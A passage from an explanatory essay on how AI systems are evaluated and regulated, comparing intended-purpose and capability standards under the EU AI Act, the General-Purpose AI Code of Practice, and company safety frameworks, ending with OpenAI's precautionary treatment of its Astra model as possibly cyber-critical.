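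A stated purpose narrows what a tester has to look for. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants, a tester knows to check first how accurately and fairly it treats applications like those it will receive. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that a test should resemble the setting in which people will use the model. The purpose also helps determine who is responsible. The company chose to sell the software for hiring, while the maker of the underlying model may never have heard of the product.

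A search for hidden abilities can also miss the most important problem. Hiring software, for example, may discriminate against some applicants while doing exactly the job its maker advertises. To find this fault, someone has to study the intended use.

The purpose standard works less well when the maker has a reason to describe the purpose narrowly, or when the purpose is very broad. A company might advertise a product as a writing aid while knowing that many customers use it to assess employees. The stated purpose of a general-purpose model rules out almost nothing, and nobody could have predicted from it whether GPT-6 Astra could read Marmont's letter. So although purpose is a good guide to the hiring software, it is a poor guide to what the model inside it can do.

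### Rules that use each standard

The European Union's AI Act uses both standards. It classes many AI systems as high-risk because of their intended purpose, such as recruitment or deciding who gets credit. The provider states this purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, but a narrow description doesn't free it from responsibility, because it must also consider misuse it could reasonably foresee. If another company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties.

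The Act classifies general-purpose models by capability instead. A model belongs to the strictest class, models with systemic risk, if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities. A company can calculate this number before anyone tests the model, but it is only a rough indication of ability. Good elicitation may make up for a large difference in training computation, so a model just below the threshold could outperform one well above it.

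The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to test their riskiest models with elicitation methods that match what relevant attackers could do, and with tools like those the model will have in actual use. In effect, the Code sets B according to who might misuse the model and how skilled and well equipped they are.

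OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the Code and a similar Californian law. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model is in the highest tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The middle tier for biology and chemistry covers models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

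These descriptions specify the task and part of the budget, but not the reliability or the cost. Because the comparison is with 2021, the trial by Hong and colleagues can't settle whether the models reached OpenAI's middle tier. It compared people using models with people using the internet in 2025.

For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, OpenAI suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is a reasonable exception to judging by capability, because the same ability to write persuasively can serve an honest campaign or a fraudulent one.

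Other companies have written elicitation into their policies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, required tests on models without safety training and allowed for the extra tools and expertise of a realistic attacker. It also called for a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels and aims to test models with the kinds of supporting software that people are likely to build around them.

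OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, but also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These positions are compatible only if the testers have comfortably more resources than the people they are worried about. Otherwise, an attacker might find what the testers missed. OpenAI says it allows for this with safety margins, and that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

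OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra before release. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet that threshold, and said this had made work on monitoring and containment more urgent. OpenAI took the risk seriously without waiting for proof that Astra had the capability, almost four months before the AI Security Institute published its network results.
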